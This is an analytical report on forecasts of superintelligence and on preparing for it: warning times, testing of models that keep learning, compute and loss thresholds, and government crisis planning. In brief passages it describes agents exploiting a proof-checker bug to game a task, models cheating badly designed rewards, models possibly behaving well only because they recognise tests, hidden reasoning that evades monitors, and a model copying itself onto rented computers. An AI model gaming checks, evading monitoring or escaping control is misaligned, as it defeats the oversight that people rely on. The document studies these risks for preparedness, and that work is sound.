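Surveys about dates give unstable answers. According to Sarma and colleagues, the 2023 survey's forecast for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047, and its forecast for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Because the headline questions were about dates, these shifts don't show whether respondents had changed their minds about what AI was missing or only about how soon someone would supply it.

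Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND finds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often still disagree. It traces this to three cruxes: whether present architectures are enough, how fast capability would rise during a takeoff, and how fast AI would spread through society. Someone can agree with Kokotajlo on the first and with Narayanan on the third. The review also points out that nobody can check how well calibrated forecasters of AGI are, because none of their forecasts has come due. It recommends using forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, without trying to settle their exact probabilities. (Language models did most of the drafting, and RAND's researchers directed the work and checked the facts.)

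### Google DeepMind's four routes

Genewein and colleagues start at human-level AI, where most forecasts end, and describe four routes to superintelligence. They define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

| Route | Main uncertainty | Closest of the three pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling computation, models and data | How much ability extra scale would add | Gradual integration |
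| Algorithmic paradigm shift | What the discovery would be and what new obstacles it would bring | Discovery after a stall |
| Many AI systems working as a group | What abilities would emerge from the group | Gradual integration |
| AI improving AI | Whether progress would explode or taper off | Any of the three |

Continual learning does not have its own row. It is included partly as an evolution of current methods and partly in the last route, because AI can improve its successors by leaving them useful data, tools and notes as well as by rewriting their code.

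Scaling is the only one of the four routes with a historical record that forecasters can fit a model to. Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts or their effects, and think such shifts would probably come after developers had hit a ceiling with present methods. Trend-based forecasts will therefore tend to leave out the second pathway, a breakthrough after a stall, so its absence from them is not evidence against it.

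They are similarly cautious about a plateau, listing seven possible bottlenecks but saying it is hard to tell which would halt progress for years and which would only slow it. One of these, the "abstraction barrier", would put the plateau near human level, at least for a single system. To illustrate this barrier, they imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models but with no science from Newton onward. They think this model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. Today's models may be confined to present-day human concepts in the same way, although large groups of them might still outperform people.

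Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a related reason to expect slower progress beyond human level: training data help a model more within the human range than above it. Recent mathematical proofs by AI don't settle the matter, since a proof can be new without introducing a new concept.

Evaluation is a second bottleneck. An AI that improves itself needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and people may be unable to grade work that is better than their own. In one study that Genewein and colleagues cite, agents working on mathematical conjectures found a bug in the proof checker that let them replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, though some agents tried to report it.

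They are less worried that research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, but a company with automated researchers could probably run 20 times as many copies within hours by taking computing power from other work.

### Kokotajlo's revised forecast

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has published the most detailed series of revisions.

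*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later. A year later, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed the forecasts only slightly.

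The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. Now everyone in the group thinks it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

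They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", a model's judgement about which ideas to pursue, gives a date before the end of 2027. Extending staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. The group also calculated from METR's findings that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, and kept only the runs of its existing simulation of AI progress that matched those findings. The median date in those runs was February 2027, but it moved later when the runs also had to match a slower pace in May.

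The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use figures from Anthropic or from METR's work there. The filtered simulation has a further problem. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, it had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. Suppose somebody had been 90% sure that the simulation was sound, and thought a speed-up this large had a 30% chance if it wasn't. They should now be only about 55% sure of it:

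0.9 × 0.04 / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.55

Keeping only the runs that fit the new data doesn't address this doubt, because every run comes from the same model. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

METR's estimate could also be wrong. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". The article adds that the most alarmed forecasters come from a small circle and that many of their premises are still hotly contested.

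### Christiano and Patel

In a November 2026 interview that Zvi quotes, Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He says he changed his view recently mainly because of how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and because of reports of faster progress at Anthropic.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that progress must slow eventually, but that there is "really no evidence" it will do so in the next four years. That lack of evidence doesn't rule out a stall, for the same reasons that smooth data can't rule one out.

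In his Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety, Christiano also said that no quantitative model or comparable past event can give a probability of AI takeover, so any figure is a subjective opinion. The one-in-three estimate is probably subjective too.

Patel's change of forecast is more informative about the route. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027.

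*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) starts from mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Ord has objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mostly want methods that work, so trying huge numbers of ideas could be extremely valuable to them. Mathematicians want deeper concepts, which grinding through conjectures doesn't necessarily produce. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because researchers had already recognised the value of attention.

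If that is right, automated researchers could find the next paradigm by searching persistently, perhaps without a stall first. But checking an idea is harder in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can often check a formal proof with little computation, whereas the transformer's full value became clear only in large and expensive training runs. Christiano accepts that AI research is messier and needs more computation, but points out that it attracts much more money and attention.

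Patel has changed his mind about the order of events, but he still thinks models lack basic learning abilities.

### Current sceptics

In late November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the same evidence with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil puts the chance that AI will set off a software intelligence explosion within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

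They disagree mainly about whether such an explosion could continue through many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be highly confident that it could, and the uncertain estimates of the returns to research support this caution.

Erdil still takes the possibility seriously. A 10–20% chance spread evenly over three years is about 3–7% a year. Christiano's estimate of one in three is roughly five to ten times as high, but it covers superintelligence by any route. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even the lower probability calls for serious planning.

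Narayanan is sceptical mainly about the consequences of laboratory progress. His machine learning conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), defends the comparison with earlier technologies "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. His view about jobs is therefore compatible with Christiano's view about capability.

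### The track record

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict how well AI would do on several benchmarks. The table compares their central forecasts for mid-2022 with the best results.

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

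Progress was far faster than the forecasters expected in mathematics, but slower in making models robust to altered images. The mathematics result came from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva wrote out its reasoning in many attempts at each problem, and the system took the most common answer. It needed no new architecture, so the contest's biggest surprise came from ordinary improvements to an existing model.

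Forecasters underestimated progress again in 2026. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Christiano says his most obvious mistake over the years has been expecting progress to be slower than it was.

But other forecasts were too fast. Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, although Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's effect on research is five months ahead of that scenario. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic, but Zvi considers the prediction clearly wrong.

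These few cases suggest that forecasters have tended to underestimate benchmark scores and progress inside AI companies, and to overestimate how quickly AI becomes dependable or spreads. That pattern fits gradual integration fairly well, but it isn't much evidence against the other pathways, because forecasters can underestimate the pace of progress whatever is causing it. The errors are a better reason to widen the range of predicted dates than to favour one pathway.

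### The same date by different routes

People who expect powerful AI at about the same time can disagree about what will produce it. In February 2026, Amodei gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within ten years. He told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he had thought since 2017 that progress comes mainly from more computation and data, without human-like learning. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate research first and then quickly overcome its weakness at learning. The introduction to Shapira's *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"* (2026) notes that Byrnes still expects a new paradigm.

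Two forecasters can agree on the probability of superintelligence but disagree about the pathway, and new evidence can make that disagreement visible. Suppose each gives a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2030. The first assigns 24 percentage points to automated research and 6 to a new paradigm, and the second does the reverse. Then AI's contribution to research stops growing for a year. Both had thought such a plateau four times as likely if automated research was not going to produce superintelligence by 2030 as if it was. After updating on this evidence, the first forecaster's probability falls to about 15%, and the second's to about 27%.

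| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 30% | 15% |
| Second forecaster | 30% | 27% |

In a survey that covered only the date, both forecasters would have given the same answer before the slowdown. Their answers would not have shown that the second forecaster had little reason to be reassured by the slowdown.

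## Warning time and preparation under each pathway

People who expect different routes to powerful AI should watch for different signs of it. Warning time is the interval between the first public or official sign of a dangerous capability and the arrival of that capability. It helps only if it is longer than the time governments and companies need to respond.

On gradual integration, a rough calculation shows how quickly that margin can shrink. The best public models can complete tasks of up to about 27 hours half the time. Suppose a dangerous project would take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of work, and that time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. Models would reach that length after

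3.6 × log₂(160 / 27) ≈ 9 months

If models take nine months to reach the new level of capability and companies keep their best models private for three months, the public has six months to prepare. If progress is twice as fast, models reach that level in about four and a half months, and the same delay leaves the public about seven weeks.

A developer could realistically keep a new model secret for three months. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training one of its unreleased models in July, and the public learned of it from METR's assessment in November.

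*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that institutions can't speed up to match AI progress. The US drug regulator, for example, must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may have delayed a COVID vaccine. If history had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. The paper concludes that governments should do the slow work, such as designing new institutions, before they know when they will need it.

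### The first signs on each pathway

If continual learning brings the jump, the first public signs will probably be commercial. Developers would offer discounts to customers who let models train on their work, as Patel predicts, and would update their models more often. Agents would also gain far more from experience than the 25% the best system gained on *Continual Learning Bench*. Developers would see this first, because each customer sees only its own copies. In December 2025, Patel forecast that human-level learning would come five to ten years after the first products, which would be ample warning. But if automated researchers invent the method, as he now expects, that period could be much shorter.

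A stall does not show what will end it. The useful sign would be a small system that learns from far fewer examples than an LLM needs, or one whose advantage grows with scale, but its inventors might be the only people who notice. Byrnes estimates that superintelligence could arrive zero to two years after the method still seems irrelevant. The transformer took more than five years to reach the general public as ChatGPT, but a compute overhang would shorten the delay for a new method. Governments might also close the teams responsible for watching for such signs during a stall, which could make any warning less effective.

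Gradual integration gives the most warning signs, and many are already visible. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes three measures that Anthropic published in September. Claude took part in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development, including the 26% that it led. Anthropic had more than 30,000 internal agents running at once, and monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. Safety work received 6% of research computing in one week of July.

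A specific dangerous ability can still arrive with little notice. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. The company announced the model in April, so defenders had about two months to prepare for its wider release, and Anthropic had known about it for longer.

The warning times in the table are rough judgements based on these forecasts and cases.

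| | Continual learning | Discovery after a stall | Gradual integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest signs | Agents that keep improving at a job, discounts for sharing work data, more frequent updates | A small system that learns from few examples, or an advantage that grows with scale | Longer time horizons, more AI-led research, fewer human approvals |
| Who sees them first | Developers, then customers | The inventors, who may be a small group | AI company staff, then outside assessors |
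| Likely warning time | One to several years after the first working products, or less if AI invents the method | Zero to two years on Byrnes's view, perhaps five if the method needs long scaling up | Years for the general trend, months for a particular ability |
| How warning could fail | The model passes its tests and changes afterwards | The discovery looks minor or stays secret, and the stall has reassured everyone | No single step seems large enough to act on |

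### Testing models that change after release

Developers usually test a model shortly before release and assume the results will still hold afterwards. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 proposal by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, argues that this assumption is already failing. It distinguishes three ways a system can learn after release: using what is in its context, writing to a memory that lasts between sessions, and changing its own weights.

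In their notation, a system's state after turn t of session s is z(s, t), which includes its memories and weights. It draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution

p(answer | z(s, t), x)

One set of tests can describe every copy of a frozen model that carries nothing over from one use to the next, because the copies never change. But two copies of a learning system with different histories can answer the same question differently, and testing every copy after every change would be impossible.

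Ordinary use can cause harmful changes in a model that keeps learning. A coding assistant that works for a security researcher might become good at breaking into computers, and a medical assistant that learns from sympathetic conversations might get worse at protecting privacy. An attacker could also steer a model with a series of chemistry lessons that each look harmless. Even one-off training has surprising side effects. When a developer rewarded a model for a "nerdy" personality, it began to mention goblins more often.

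Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing trajectories, the paths along which a system's behaviour develops. This would work as follows:

1. Before release, evaluators put many copies through long series of sessions. Some follow a script, some involve simulated users who react to the system, and some let the system choose what to do next.
2. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause its learning and measure both what it can do and what it tends to do.
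3. They use these records to train a monitor that predicts how a copy will change, given its present state and the inputs it is about to receive.
4. After release, the monitor watches real copies and warns when one is heading towards dangerous behaviour or becoming hard to predict.

The number of simulated trajectories limits how small a failure rate evaluators can rule out. If 1,000 trajectories all end safely, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100,000 copies at work, that rate would mean about 300 dangerous ones. The estimate also assumes that real users behave like simulated ones, which attackers won't.

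There may also be a limit to how far ahead evaluators can predict, as in weather forecasting. Suppose a small difference between two copies of a system doubles every ten sessions. A measurement error of 0.1% would then grow to 100% in about 100 sessions, and measuring ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about 33 sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know whether AI systems behave like this. They also warn that a system might settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, and that evaluators can't prove they have found every pattern.

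Pacchiardi and colleagues propose starting with today's systems, which already learn through context and memory, and favoring designs that make prediction easier. For instance, a developer could limit how much a copy learns before it is tested again, or add a mechanism that reverses recent learning when the monitor can no longer track the system. These measures are voluntary, and the paper leaves enforcement to later work.

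The proposal suits continual learning best. It would also help with gradual integration, where memory files can change how an agent behaves. If developers pool lessons by retraining, each update is a new model that they could in principle run ordinary tests on before release, but tests that take two weeks would be too slow for daily updates. A brain-like algorithm would need trajectory tests more than any LLM, because it would never stop learning. On Byrnes's timetable, though, evaluators might have little time to run them.

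### Legal thresholds for computation

Legislators have often used training computation to decide which models need special rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These thresholds are convenient because a developer knows its computing budget before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

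Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that such laws largely assume that AI advances through larger pretraining runs. Reasoning models had already weakened that assumption. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), who worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, found in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains of 2025 had come largely without larger training runs. Anthropic has since said that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so they would fall below California's threshold.

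A fixed compute threshold also covers a smaller share of capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer can match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations in about two years. At sixfold a year, it takes about 15 months.

Compute thresholds leave the largest gap on the second pathway. Byrnes estimates that training a human-level system would take about 2 × 10²² operations, which is 500 times below the EU's threshold and 5,000 times below California's, so neither would cover it. Lowering the thresholds that far would also cover a great many harmless models. But if the new method needed a data centre full of existing chips, as in the overhang scenario, its first large run would probably cross both thresholds.

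A legal threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would give little warning of learning on the job. Suppose a model starts at 5 × 10²⁵ operations and its developer spends 10²² a day on updates. Even if the law counts every update, the model would take 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to reach the threshold. Under gradual integration, a company can give an agent better tools or more authority without any training.

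A low compute threshold can still be useful as a first filter for deciding which developers must report to a regulator. Under the EU's law, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. This partly makes up for the threshold's weakness, but someone has to notice the capabilities first.

### Company thresholds for automated research

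Some AI companies have set capability thresholds for their models, including for how much the models contribute to AI research. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that a company can approach such a threshold without a clear moment of crossing it.

In February, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not come close to fully automating research. Because the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed that the report had shown this.

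The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its software. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would both have chosen it. Five people initially gave other answers. Anthropic then contacted them to clarify, which METR thought could have led them to lower their estimates. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, surveying more people and using neutral wording.

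METR pointed out a more basic problem with the threshold, which was that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. For example, models might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. By the last-bottleneck calculation, automating 90% of the work could make it up to ten times as fast without crossing a threshold of full automation. METR suggested watching algorithmic efficiency and spending on research, which should change earlier than staff opinions about replacement.

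METR was reassured about Opus 4.6 mainly by other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. Evidence from public use comes only after release, so it isn't available for a model that only the company has used.

Anthropic also has a threshold for acceleration, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development. In August the company still put the speed-up below twofold, but Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in that estimate because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR later said that the public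 version of the August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

That autumn, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to warn that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, as quoted by Zvi. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company had not yet found that any current model met the definition. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might not the next time. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same policy alongside METR's November assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already met the definition, according to Zvi.

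Part of the disagreement may come from the words "attributable to AI". On METR's central estimate, the total pace had doubled, but AI by itself accounted for only a 1.67-fold speed-up. If the threshold means that the total pace has doubled, Anthropic had reached it. If it means that AI alone must double the pace, the total would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate, assuming AI still caused 80% of the extra pace:

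2.67 / (1 + 0.2 × 1.67) ≈ 2

Both totals are within the range of 1.3 to 3 that METR considered plausible, so better measurement might not have settled the matter. A company could partly avoid this problem by writing the formula into its policy, and by starting protective work at a lower level, such as 1.3, so that a late or disputed reading would do less damage.

These thresholds are designed for gradual integration. They might also detect continual learning if models became better researchers through practice and the company measured them often. A breakthrough by people who used little AI would not trigger a threshold for automated research, and a small laboratory might not have such a threshold.

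### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that AI companies use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to limit progress. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the pretraining loss. If the loss is L, the model gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of e^(−L) on average (a geometric mean). The table converts OpenAI's figures for predicting its own code into these probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

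| Loss | Average probability of the correct fragment | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants companies to agree not to train models below a set pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard, for example by finding a successor to reading models' written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. He argues that new abilities arise mainly in pretraining, while later training brings them out. Loss also works as a measure no matter how much of the research AI has done.

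Tracking loss could provide warning before anyone knows what a model can do. OpenAI's loss was falling by about 0.156 a year in 2026, and at that pace it would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, the same drop would have taken nearly three years.

The proposal has no first limit or date yet, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Microsoft's AI chief objects that companies' scores are not directly comparable. Developers use different test texts and divide text into fragments differently. Pachocki accepts this difficulty and adds that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some text is unpredictable. The same change in the score could mean much more later on. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.76 to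 0.68 would remove half.

In a December reply for Anthropic, Kaplan objected to a limit based on loss because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Such a limit would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

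The second objection is that developers could game the measure. Under a limit, a company would benefit from a worse score. It could get one by leaving text that resembles the test out of the training data, and the model would still be almost as useful.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat for higher scores. Anthropic's recent models give this worry some support, as the company's automated misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But larger models are also better at recognising tests, which may be the only reason they behaved better.

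Kaplan agrees that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. He would combine several measures, including capability scores after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. This combination is more convincing than a limit on loss alone, but would be harder to turn into one rule that competitors could check.

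Loss would be a very good indicator of some versions of the second pathway. If somebody found a much better way to predict text, the loss would fall sharply before the company had turned the model into a product. But loss wouldn't reveal a brain-like algorithm that didn't learn by predicting text. It would also show little of what a model learned on the job, since a model can become much better at bookkeeping without predicting OpenAI's code any better.

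Under the gradual integration pathway, loss reflects better pretraining but not the effects of tools, permissions or later training. Zvi notes that loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years. Anyone relying on it would have seen a stall during some of the fastest progress AI had made.

### Commitments, assessors and incident reports

A capability-triggered commitment, also called an if-then commitment, sets out in advance what a company will do if a model reaches a particular level of capability. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must secure the model's weights before using it further. The trigger doesn't depend on how the model got the ability, so such commitments can help on all three pathways, but each pathway needs different tests. A model that keeps learning needs retesting after release. A model based on a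 new discovery may need testing during training, because it could pass several triggers in one run.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) add in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders can't reliably confirm when a company has crossed one. They think commercial pressure usually overrides voluntary restraint unless governments can verify and enforce companies' commitments.

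In late November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build more capable ones. He also wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches, a critical engineering blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when training begins.

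A compulsory wait would be easier to trust, and it would give evaluators time to test a new model, whether it came from a discovery or from small improvements. It would work less well if a model learned continuously, because there might be no moment when a new model begins. It would also come too late if a single training run turned a weak system into a superintelligence, which Byrnes does not rule out.

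Outside assessors working inside companies can address the verification problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. This kind of access lets independent assessors see a warning sign sooner after the company does. The public still learns only what the company allows, as Anthropic's redactions to the November assessment showed.

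Assessors would be most useful for gradual integration, where the evidence is spread across test scores, spending and interviews. They could also compare a model that keeps learning with the version its developer first released. They would help with a breakthrough only if it happened at a company they were watching, and a small group with a new algorithm and a few graphics cards would probably have no assessor.

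Incident reporting is useful on the pathways where weaker systems cause smaller harms first, which should be true of gradual integration and probably of continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare it to how drug regulators collect reports of side effects after approving a drug. Suppose learning on the job makes one copy in 10,000 dangerous. Among 100,000 copies there would be about ten cases, possibly at ten different companies, and each company might treat its case as a fluke. A regulator that received all ten reports could recognise the pattern.

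After a discovery, there might be no minor incidents to report, because the new systems could be too weak to cause harm for years and then become very strong within months. Incident reports would still show how well companies and governments handle an emergency, and handling one is useful practice for any pathway.

### Planning responses without predicting the route

Mengesha and colleagues propose capability-based planning, which starts from what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. Defence and disaster planners already use it. The usual alternative is to rank risks by likelihood and harm and prepare for the worst ones. Britain prepared for pandemics this way, with influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain's preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

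Likelihoods are especially uncertain for AI. The British risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with an annual chance below 1 in 100,000. It could exclude a breakthrough after a stall on both grounds until shortly before it happened.

The planners first collect varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They describe each scenario by three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, and look for one scenario for each of the eight combinations in every class. This guards against a narrow list like the US government's 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism.

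They then list government capabilities, each written as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment". For each scenario, raters ask whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

Finally, the government chooses a rule for setting priorities. Under a "no-regret" rule, for instance, it counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects. Under another rule, it counts only capabilities that are indispensable in the most severe scenarios. The ratings stay the same under each rule, so the government can compare rules with little extra work.

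In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of their 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive actions, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed system in 32%. Most capabilities would not be usable in time unless the government prepared them.

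The loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. Some required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Improving one capability would then help much less than raising all 12 to a high standard.

These results are tentative, because the research team did the rating itself and no capability had more than two ratings. The approach is still the best one when the pathway is uncertain. If a model copies itself onto rented computers, someone has to detect it, and one agency has to take charge and have the legal power to make the cloud company shut it down. This is true whether the model learned on the job, came from a new algorithm or was the latest in a long series of models.

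The scenarios lean towards sudden events. Mengesha and colleagues chose cases with clear triggers or visible harm, and found that most fit a British government scenario called "Take-off" better than one called "Slow Burn". No capability was indispensable in one power-concentration scenario, which they say may mean it was not a problem for emergency response. Capability-based planning can therefore help on all three pathways once a crisis begins, but it does little about harm that never becomes a crisis.

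### When no single step prompts action

Slow progress gives people more time, but they may not use it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observe that reasoning models went from a new development to everyday tools in less than a year, and that abilities that would once have startled people got only brief mentions in product announcements. They think this makes it hard to keep track of how quickly AI is improving.

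The way people define a warning can make this worse. Suppose a government agrees to review its AI policy whenever a model beats the previous record on the Epoch index by at least ten points. If a new record comes every three months and each is four points higher than the last, the record will rise 16 points a year without ever triggering a review. If the government instead compares each model with the record at the time of its last review, the third new record will trigger a review after nine months.

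Disagreement can also delay action. Mengesha and colleagues compare AI thresholds to climate negotiations, where disputes over where a dangerous threshold lies have blocked cooperation. Under gradual integration, people will nearly always be able to argue reasonably that the latest model is only slightly different from the one before. Reviews on fixed dates would help because they wouldn't require agreement that a threshold had been crossed.

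To detect the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a government would have to measure its own dependence on AI, for example by tracking how much of its tax revenue comes from AI companies and how many essential services it could still run without AI. Dates and index scores would not be enough, because the loss could continue even if models stopped improving. The government would also have to decide what level of dependence was too high while it could still act.
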